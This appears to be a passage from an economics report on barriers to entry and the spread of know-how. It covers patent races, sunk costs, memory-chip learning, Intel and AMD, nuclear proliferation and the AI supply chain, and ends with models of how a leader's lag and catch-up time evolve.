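A leader can also acquire the invention or resource that would let a rival in. In 1982 Gilbert and Newbery argued that a monopolist has more reason than an entrant to win a patent race. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit with the investment minus its profit without it. Suppose an entrant needs only a patent to compete in the market above. If the entrant gets it and the two firms then choose their output at the same time, each makes 30 units and earns 900. The patent is therefore worth 900 to the entrant. It is worth 1,125 to the monopolist, which earns 2,025 if it gets the patent and 900 if the entrant does.

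The monopolist will outbid the entrant even for an invention it has no use for. Norbäck and Persson (2020) call the result a "sleeping patent", which a firm develops to protect its market and leaves unused. Buying one is purely strategic because it doesn't make the firm more efficient.

Two objections limit the argument. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, observed that it assumes nobody can sell a patent. If firms can trade patents, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and one firm then buys out the other. The market still ends up with a monopoly, though the monopolist may be a different firm. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that research succeeds on schedule and found that the established firm invests less than its challenger and wins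 less often, because its invention would partly replace its own sales.

Having several leaders creates a further problem, because each would prefer the others to pay to keep an entrant out. If two firms share the example market and a third enters, each leader's profit falls from 900 to about 506. Each leader would therefore pay up to about 394 to prevent entry, while the entrant would pay up to about 506 to get in. The two leaders could outbid the entrant together, but neither would do so alone.

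Patents matter little in AI, where Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But by the same reasoning, a single dominant AI company would have good reason to buy scarce chips, a research team or a promising start-up just to deny them to others. When several companies share the lead, each has less reason to spend the money.

### Costs that grow with the market

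The economist John Sutton explained in 1991 why a large market often attracts no more firms than a small one. Suppose the firms in a market earn 900 in total and each must sink 100 to take part. The market has room for nine firms. If total earnings grow tenfold and the cost stays at 100, there is room for 90. But if customers mostly buy the best product, every firm has a reason to spend more on research or advertising as the market grows. If the spending needed to keep up also rises tenfold, to 1,000, there is still room for only nine.

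Sutton called these costs endogenous because competition between the firms determines them, whereas the setup cost of a basic factory depends mainly on technology. In his account, firms spend to win customers, and this spending keeps others out even if no firm intends it to. This depends on buyers being willing to switch to a better product. If most are satisfied with a cheaper and slightly worse one, small firms can survive at the bottom of the market.

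### Complementary assets

Whoever controls the means of manufacturing, distributing and maintaining an invention can profit from it even if the know-how is public. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj take this idea from David Teece, who in 1986 called such resources complementary assets. They give the example of insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution, although patents on its formulations expired more than two decades ago.

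A leader's assets keep entrants out only if others can't easily rent or copy them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, and an academic group quickly followed with a rival system, RoseTTAFold. The training data were public, a university could meet the computing needs, and the users were scientists who needed little support.

A firm usually acquires complementary assets as a by-product of running its business well, but it can refuse to share them as a strategy to keep competitors out. It can also buy up more of an input than it needs, which Holt and Scheffman list among the ways a dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs.

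### Barriers in frontier AI

Training a frontier model is a sunk cost of the kind Sutton described. In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era. At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, though the cost rises more slowly because chips improve. But a company that gives up can recover some of the money by reselling its chips or renting them out.

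It is unclear whether customers will keep paying for the best AI. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, treats the share of the market that cheap, "good enough" AI will capture as an open question. If that share is large, a newcomer can make money without matching the leaders' spending, though it may still have no chance of reaching the frontier.

Suppliers are much more concentrated than the developers who depend on them. Akimitsu compared the stages of the AI supply chain using figures available in July 2026.

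| Stage | Largest share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

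New AI developers can buy from a monopoly supplier at the same price as established ones, and ASML gains when demand for chips grows. The monopoly becomes a barrier to entry if supplies run short and the leaders hold the contracts, or if the supplier also competes with its customers. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses to sell to such competitors. The largest cloud companies rent computers to AI developers and also develop their own models. CNAS warns that this vertical integration, along with deals in which suppliers finance their customers, may increase concentration.

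For some inputs, only a refusal to sell would hinder a competitor. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent rise in the input's price adds only 0.1 percent to that cost. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

Electricity may give early movers a more lasting advantage. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. A developer that secured its power supply early can expand while a later one waits. This is a barrier even on the narrow definition, whether or not the leader intended it, because the newcomer faces a delay that the leader avoided.

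Users give a front-runner another advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a loop in which users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Unusual requests are particularly valuable because a developer can't easily anticipate them. The loop is a by-product of serving customers, and its strength is uncertain. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether user feedback would favour the largest firms. Any gain must also be large enough to matter next to the public text and specially commissioned data that every developer can buy.

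Research itself may create a stronger loop. Choi and colleagues, drawing on work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, explain that a laboratory with better internal models can develop the next model faster. In 2024, Google said AI generated more than 25 percent of its new code. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The leader's advantage depends on using better models than its rivals can. If it sells its best model to everyone, followers can use that model too. Keeping the model internal gives the leader a larger head start but means losing sales. A company might also keep a model internal for safety reasons and still gain the head start.

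Switching costs protect a leader's hold on its customers more than its lead in technology. An AI agent that has learned a person's preferences and connects to their other software is hard to replace, because a new agent has to learn those preferences and be connected again. Much of this difficulty comes from making a useful product. It becomes a strategy when a company makes it needlessly hard for customers to take their history elsewhere.

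A leader could even design its model to deter entrants. *Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies firms that sell predictions to a customer who can average several of them. Averaging reduces random errors, so a second model is worth buying. In their analysis, an established firm may choose a model with larger systematic errors than is best for the customer, because this makes entry unprofitable. The analysis covers simple statistical prediction, so it shows that the tactic is possible, not that any AI company uses it.

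### Entry since 2024

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues predicted that patents and secrecy would not keep new developers out for long, but that control of complementary assets would still concentrate the market. These assets included computing power, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data and user feedback. They expected newcomers to mostly build applications on top of the incumbents' models, much as small companies write apps for smartphones.

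Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence on secrecy was the leak of Meta's Llama model. Meta offered the model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had put the trained parameters online. Developers produced improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and universities were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic after the leak, so Azoulay and colleagues thought the other assets would matter more than secrecy.

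The entry of new developers since then supports their view of secrecy. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models in 2025, with a concentration index of about 490 by developer, the same as for roughly 20 developers with equal shares. This count includes many models besides the best one at each date. Many newcomers trained their own models, contrary to the prediction that they would stay in the application layer. Usage is also spread widely, at least on OpenRouter, though developers who choose a marketplace of many models are probably more willing than most to switch.

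Revenue and capability fit the prediction better. Closed providers took nearly all the revenue on the same marketplace in mid-2025, and the most capable models still come from a few American companies. Concentration by country has also increased. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of developers rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in the first seven months of 2026, although the latest figure rests on only 23 models. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. Complementary assets may be keeping out firms from most countries without stopping many Chinese and American firms from entering.

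Azoulay and colleagues foresaw one way the market might stay open. A "rogue" technology giant could give its models away to attract talent, gain influence over standards or sell related services, as Google did with the Android phone system. They had Meta in mind. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter. Several companies, not just one, were giving models away, which lowered the cost of entry for everyone who builds on them.

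### States that keep other states out

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of leaders acting together to deter entrants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire the weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

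Supply controls make it harder for competitors to enter. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on sales of sensitive equipment. American export controls on AI chips are based on a similar idea. Each nuclear exporter still has a reason to sell anyway, because it earns the whole profit from a sale while all the nuclear powers bear the risk. The same problem arises when two firms could jointly outbid an entrant but neither wants to pay.

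Security guarantees instead reduce the prize, because a country gains less from its own bomb if a nuclear-armed ally will defend it. The promise has to be credible. American troops stationed in West Germany and South Korea helped make it credible, much as sunk capacity helps make a firm's threats to entrants credible. When the United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971, the South Korean government started a secret weapons programme. It backed down a few years later under American pressure, which included threats to the alliance.

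The harshest method is to attack a rival's facilities. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An attack can also make the target want a bomb more. Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear programme after the 1981 bombing, and the programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Nuclear powers deliberately try to keep other countries from getting the bomb, unlike a firm that excludes rivals by being more efficient. The effect of their efforts is hard to measure because many countries never wanted nuclear weapons and would have stayed out anyway. Some also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. Failures are easier to identify. In 1977 the Soviet Union alerted the United States to a South African test site, and both countries pressed South Africa not to use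 it. South Africa held no test there that year but went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled.

A threat to attack becomes less credible as the entrant nears success, because a state with a bomb can strike back. Even conventional weapons may deter an attack. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in reply. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no state attacked it.

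## How does know-how reach followers, and what slows it?

Rivals usually find out what a leader has made within a year or two. Making it themselves takes longer, because besides a description they need people who can understand it, unwritten practical skills, and the right equipment.

### The channels

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American industries about how firms learn about a competitor's technology. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

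| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Patent documents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

These ratings are opinions, and the averages hide large differences between industries. For new processes, hiring a rival's researchers was the highest-rated method in one group of 43 industries, at 5.1, but its rating was only 2.4 in another group of 19.

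The principles and results in scientific papers spread fairly quickly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the delay and found that science typically took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, compared with 4.8 years for the same firms' technology. Companies have a reason to publish work that rivals will read. Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers show their skill to future employers. Rivals can also learn something when publication suddenly stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

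People who change jobs take unwritten skills with them. Former employees founded the disk-drive start-ups that pioneered new formats. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) describes a common view that Silicon Valley's chip companies learned from one another because engineers moved between them so often. Japanese engineers changed jobs less often, but the government-owned telephone company NTT passed chip designs and production methods to manufacturers.

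Reverse engineering means taking a rival's product apart to see how it works. It is less useful for learning how the product is made, because a firm can buy a rival's product but usually can't inspect the rival's factory.

Suppliers spread know-how through the machines they sell. A chip maker that buys the newest equipment benefits from what the supplier learned while serving the leader. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) cites a finding that progress in microprocessors depended partly on improvements by equipment makers.

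A leader can agree to share its know-how through a licence. Samsung entered the market for 64K memory chips in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. However, according to Levin and colleagues, established chip makers widely licensed patents to one another but rarely to a newcomer until it had won a significant share of the market. Licensing therefore helped existing followers more than entrants.

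Spies can obtain what nobody would publish or license. They are better at delivering documents than skills, since the engineers who receive a stolen drawing usually can't phone the designer when a part doesn't fit. (A stolen AI model is a partial exception, because the thief can run it at once without knowing how to train the next one.)

Sometimes knowing that an idea works is enough to make a firm pursue it. Suppose a project costs 40 and earns 100 if the idea works, and a firm thinks the chance of that is one in three. It would lose about 7 on average, so it doesn't start. If a rival then shows that the idea works, and second place still earns 100, the firm can expect a profit of 60, even if the rival reveals no details.

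### Absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge

Firms do research partly so that they can learn from others, as Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued. In their model, the knowledge that a firm gains is

z = M + a(θR + T)

Here *M* is the firm's own research, *R* is its rivals' research, θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The fraction *a* is the firm's absorptive capacity, which grows with its own research.

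Diffusion tends to help followers that are already active in research more than entrants, because they can absorb more of what others discover. Suppose rivals do 200 units of research, half of it leaks, and universities add 20, creating a shared pool of 120 units. A firm that does 10 units of its own research and can absorb a tenth of the pool gains 12 units from it, while a firm that does 40 and can absorb half gains 60.

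Cohen and Levinthal showed that firms may do more research when rivals can copy it, because each firm needs its own research to benefit from everyone else's. Economists had generally expected them to do less.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to recognize and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore find it hard to return, because it can no longer tell which developments matter.

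The evidence on what builds absorptive capacity is mixed. *Learning by Doing and Plant Characteristics* found that plants with a more skilled workforce learned more from other firms' production experience, but that research intensity made no difference. Skilled engineers and technicians may matter more than a research laboratory when a firm is learning to manufacture something.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can use but can't fully put into words, such as telling from the sound of a machine that it needs adjusting. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and every successful team had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

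Chip makers have similar trouble even within one company. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they worked, so the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. Intel tries to limit this loss through its Copy Exactly! policy, which requires each factory to reproduce the development plant's equipment and settings. A rival has no access to that plant, so it presumably misses much more of the knowledge.

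### What copying costs

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of legal copying. They studied 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what it would take to imitate the other 14. The imitation costs included research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing.

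Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Costs varied widely. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original innovation. One product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents did not disclose.

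Patents did not slow imitators much. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, though the figure for drugs was about 30 percent. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

Information leaks to rivals faster than they can act on it. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

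How far behind a follower finishes depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose a product takes the leader four years to develop and the follower 70 percent as long, which is 2.8 years. A follower that hears of the leader's decision after 15 months and starts at once will finish less than a month after the leader. A follower that waits until the product is on sale will finish 2.8 years after it. (The first follower would probably need more than 2.8 years, since it would have no finished product to examine.)

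Levin and colleagues also asked the managers they surveyed how much it costs to copy a rival's invention and how long it takes, and the answers varied with the invention's importance. For a typical unpatented product, the most common estimates were 26 to 50 percent of the innovator's research cost and six months to a year. For a major patented product, they were 76 to 100 percent and one to three years. In 30 of 127 industries, copying a major patented product cost more than the original research, and in another 12 the managers thought nobody could copy it in time to matter. Guided missiles were very expensive to copy even though patents gave them little protection, presumably because they are so complex.

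The cost of copying also seems to affect how many firms an industry has. Mansfield reports that industries were less concentrated where imitation was cheap, though the data were limited.

### Memory chips

Early in the production of a new memory chip, up to 90 percent of the output may be defective. With experience, a manufacturer can reduce that to less than 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much of this experience manufacturers gained from one another. They used quarterly shipments from 32 companies for seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price.

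The study measured a firm's experience as its own past output plus a fraction of other firms' output. A fraction of 0 would mean firms learned nothing from their rivals, and 1 would mean they learned as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for other firms in the same country and 0.32 for foreign firms, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made as from one made by another firm, and national borders made no clear difference. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20 percent.

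Learning from other firms' output greatly reduces a leader's cost advantage. Suppose the world has produced 200 million chips, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower 10 million. If firms learned only from their own output, the leader would have four times the follower's experience and its costs would be 36 percent lower. If each chip made by another firm instead adds 0.3 as much experience as a firm's own, the leader's experience is equivalent to 88 million chips (40 + 0.3 × 160) and the follower's to 67 million (10 + 0.3 × 190). The leader's costs are then about 8 percent lower than the follower's, and about 12 percent lower than those of an entrant that has never made a chip.

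Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next in only two of seven generations, and then only weakly, so each new generation gave followers another chance. One leading firm would introduce a generation and often face up to 20 competitors later.

The 1994 study does not show how the knowledge travelled. Some of it may have moved through deliberate exchange, such as joint ventures or conversations between engineers, rather than leaks. In 1987, 14 leading American chip makers set up the research consortium Sematech. Irwin and Klenow (1996) explain in *Sematech* that firms can gain from such cooperation because much production knowledge does not spill over by itself. The 1994 study also covers only companies that succeeded in making memory chips, so its finding that knowledge crossed borders easily applies to firms that already had the capacity to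 absorb it.

### Intel and AMD

In microprocessors, AMD spent about a quarter as much on research as Intel, yet its chips were sometimes better from 1999 onward. Goettler and Gordon explain this partly by the ease of catching up. In their model, each firm tries every quarter to make its chip 20 percent faster. Its chance of success is

ax / (1 + ax)

where *x* is its research spending and *a* is its efficiency per dollar. A firm that is *n* steps of 20 percent behind the frontier is about 3.9 × √n times as efficient as it would be at the frontier. Suppose a firm at the frontier spends enough to have a 20 percent chance of success. If the same firm were one step behind, the same budget would give it a 50 percent chance. Four steps behind, the chance would be 66 percent.

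Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, but they did not observe knowledge passing between the companies. They inferred the follower's advantage mainly from how close together the two firms stayed. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) point out in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that the assumption helps the model explain why the firms' chips never differed much in quality. The 3.9 figure could therefore reflect anything that helps a follower, including cross-licensing and the ease of aiming at a known target.

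In simulations of two equally efficient firms without this advantage, the follower gives up once it is seven steps behind, when the leader's chip is about 3.6 times as fast. When the advantage makes catching up easier, the firms are usually level or one step apart. There is also less to gain from leading, because the leader is worth about $75 billion more than the follower, rather than over $300 billion more.

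The spread of know-how reduces the incentive to get ahead but keeps the follower in the race. The frontier advanced in 50 percent of quarters when catching up was easier and in 44 percent when it wasn't. But Goettler and Gordon found that weaker spillovers speed up innovation as long as the follower doesn't quit.

Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology extensively, which helped keep AMD in the race. Three smaller companies, Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA, tried to break into their market in the 1990s and early 2000s, but none succeeded.

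### Waves of entry and shakeouts

In many other industries, the spread of know-how brought in dozens of competitors. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper (1982) counted the American producers of 46 new products over several decades and found a common pattern. At first, one firm or a few had the market to themselves. Then many others entered, and the number of producers levelled off. A shakeout then removed about 40 percent of producers on average, after which the number stayed fairly stable.

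Rajshree Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that the time before competitors entered the market for a new product fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

Gort and Klepper thought entry depended on where new know-how came from. While a product is young, many improvements come from outside the established firms, for example from independent inventors or equipment makers, and a newcomer can use them to enter. Later improvements come mostly from the established firms' own experience, which newcomers lack.

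Klepper (1996) explained why the number of firms can fall even if copying is easy. Suppose a research project costs 100 and reduces the cost of each unit by 1. A firm that makes 1,000 units gains 900 from it, while a firm that makes 50 units loses 50. Large firms therefore do more of this research, their costs fall, and they expand. Prices fall too. Eventually newcomers, which have to start small, can't make a profit, so entry stops, and the smallest and least innovative firms leave. In Klepper's model, everyone can copy a new product feature one period after it appears, but small firms are still at a disadvantage because they make too few units to gain as much from cost-cutting research.

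American car manufacturing followed this pattern. About 270 companies were making cars in 1909, and fewer than ten remained by the 1960s. Early entrants tended to survive longest, as Klepper's model predicts, because they had more time to grow. Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald (1994) offered another explanation for shakeouts, based on the tyre industry. In their account, a single major invention makes large-scale production cheaper, and firms that fail to adopt it go out of business.

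The sequence of sprint, deterrence and renewed entry may therefore need a fourth stage, in which the number of competitors falls again. Not every industry reaches that stage. The number of American laser manufacturers grew for about three decades without a severe shakeout. Surgeons, factories and telephone companies need different lasers, so a firm's success in one market did not give it an advantage in all the others.

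### The Soviet bomb

On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, had expected the Soviet effort to take as long as 20 years, partly because he believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, were much closer when they warned in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

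The Soviet Union learned from the American atomic bomb project through several channels. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work. A few days later the American government published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the project had produced its nuclear material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

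The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its first atomic bomb. Soviet physicists could make good use of the stolen information because they had studied fission before the war. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than the first.

Despite all this help, the copy took about 1.3 times as long as the original, compared with the average of 0.70 that Mansfield reports for commercial products. The Soviet crash programme ran for four years from August 1945, whereas the American project needed about three years from mid-1942. A shortage of uranium was a major reason. The Soviet Union had to find and mine the ore and then build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium, none of which spies could supply.

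### Later nuclear programmes

By the 1960s, designing a simple nuclear bomb was no longer a serious obstacle for trained physicists. In 1964 a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they did not have to build the bomb or obtain the nuclear material.

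Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that such exercises understate the importance of tacit knowledge. They interviewed American weapons designers, who stressed the judgement they had acquired through years of work and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The Livermore experiment suggests that physicists could recover a crude design fairly quickly, though perhaps not a modern, compact one.

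Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower even though more information is available. Jacques Hymans (2012) found that all seven states that began dedicated weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they needed about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists' work. The slowdown may also be due to stricter export controls after 1974, or to the fact that the states with the strongest industries had mostly gone first.

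Pakistan and Libya show how much the use of acquired know-how depends on the recipient. In the early 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. Khan took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya received thousands of parts and even a bomb design, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Pakistan had many more trained scientists and engineers than Libya.

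### Money, organisation and complexity

A state that knows how to build a weapon may still be unable to afford it or use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that military innovations spread slowly when they cost a lot and require armed forces to reorganise.

Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and by 1942 every navy could see what carriers did in the Pacific. Few navies followed, because a carrier is expensive and its crew must learn to launch and land aircraft safely on a moving ship. Nuclear weapons are also expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it because it did not fit the way they were organised.

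High costs protect the richest states, but the need to reorganise can put an established power at a disadvantage. It has old habits and career structures to change, while a newcomer can start afresh.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that growing complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to copy. Britain's HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, but Germany had comparable ships by 1909. Aircraft were still fairly easy to copy in the 1940s. After three American B-29 bombers landed on Soviet territory in 1944, Soviet engineers took them apart, and a copy flew in 1947, about two years after Stalin ordered it.

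A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts and millions of lines of code. A small change in one component can cause problems in several others, and experienced teams hold much of the knowledge needed to solve them. China had access to stolen data on American aircraft, but its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and its early versions used Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli concluded that a rising power can no longer count on catching up cheaply by imitation.

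Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, *International Security*, later that year. The argument may not extend far beyond fighters, which are among the hardest weapons to copy. Small military drones rely largely on commercial parts and have spread to many states and armed groups. A rival may also be able to threaten a leader without copying its best weapons. For example, China has built long-range missiles that can attack aircraft carriers, which is cheaper than matching the American carrier fleet.

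Later events also suggest that complexity delays a determined follower but doesn't stop it. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying. Three months later, the United States chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. Test flights don't show how well the Chinese aircraft will perform in service, but China no longer appears to be 12 years behind.

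## When does a lead grow, and when does it erode?

A leader's own progress widens its lead, while the spread of its know-how narrows it again. One equation can describe the balance. Suppose the leader gains *v* points of capability a month and the follower gains *a* points from its own research. Diffusion closes a fraction *d* of the gap *G* each month. The gap then changes each month by

v − a − dG

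Diffusion helps the follower more when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy. Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month, while the follower gains 0.5 on its own plus an eighth of the gap through diffusion (d = 0.125). At a gap of 12 points, diffusion adds 1.5 points a month, so the follower advances by 2 and catches up some. At a gap of 2 points, diffusion adds only 0.25, so the follower advances by 0.75 and falls further behind. At a gap of 4 points, both advance by 1 point a month, so the gap holds steady.

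In general, the gap settles where its monthly change is zero, at (v − a) / d. Dividing by the leader's speed converts this into months:

steady lag = (1 − a/v) / d

In the example, the lag is (1 − 0.5) / 0.125 = 4 months. The formula can also give the diffusion rate from a known lag. If a follower stays four months behind and its own research is half as fast as the leader's, diffusion must be closing 12.5 percent of the gap each month.

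A head start has no lasting effect in this model, because the gap moves toward 4 points wherever it begins, closing half of the remaining distance every five and a half months. Secrecy that halved diffusion would double the long-run lag to eight months. A chip shortage that cut the follower's own research to a quarter of the leader's speed would raise it to six months. If both competitors doubled their speed, the lag would stay at four months but the gap would double to 8 points, so the difference in capability can grow even when the lag in months is constant.

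### Catch-up time

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs longer to draw level than its lag suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the catch-up time from the same gap equation:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

In the example, the catch-up time is 5.5 months, longer than the four-month lag. Based on Mozilla's figures for open-weight models, the catch-up time would be shorter than the lag. But that calculation assumes that open models would keep up their recent pace after the leader stopped, and some of that pace may depend on the leader's progress.

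A lag alone does not show how much the follower depends on the leader. All three followers below are four months behind.

| Follower's own speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the gap closed by diffusion each month | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Lag after a year if diffusion stops instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5.5 months | 10 months |
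| 10% | 22.5% | 10.2 months | 14.8 months |

A leader facing the last of these followers could pause for most of a year, or could leave it far behind by cutting off its sources. Neither strategy would work nearly as well against the first follower.

Gan's main scenario has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Fitting the model to them implies that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. That share is sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the same catch-up time, the share is 94 percent for a lag of four months and 58 percent for a lag of eight.

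A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, a follower at the leader's level of capability would work at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could stay ahead by devoting less than 1 percent of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, but it would lose most of its margin. If the leader in the first example slowed from 1 point a month to 0.7, the gap would settle at 1.6 points and the catch-up time would fall from 5.5 months to 2.7.

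Growth in computing power also shortens the catch-up time, even when the gap does not change. Suppose both sides stop research but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly restarted research at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause.

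A follower that overtakes a stopped leader can still lose the race, because it has nobody left to copy. In one of Gan's cases, the follower overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first.

### When a lead feeds itself

In the simple gap equation, diffusion eventually stops any lead from growing. A lead can grow without limit only if being ahead makes the leader faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models how this could happen between two economies with very advanced AI. The model tracks three gaps: technology (how capable each side's AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and hardware (the chips and data centres that run it).

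These gaps affect one another. Better technology encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. Each gap also has its own growth parameter, which is negative if the gap shrinks by itself as know-how spreads or the other side catches up, and positive if the gap grows by itself.

If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

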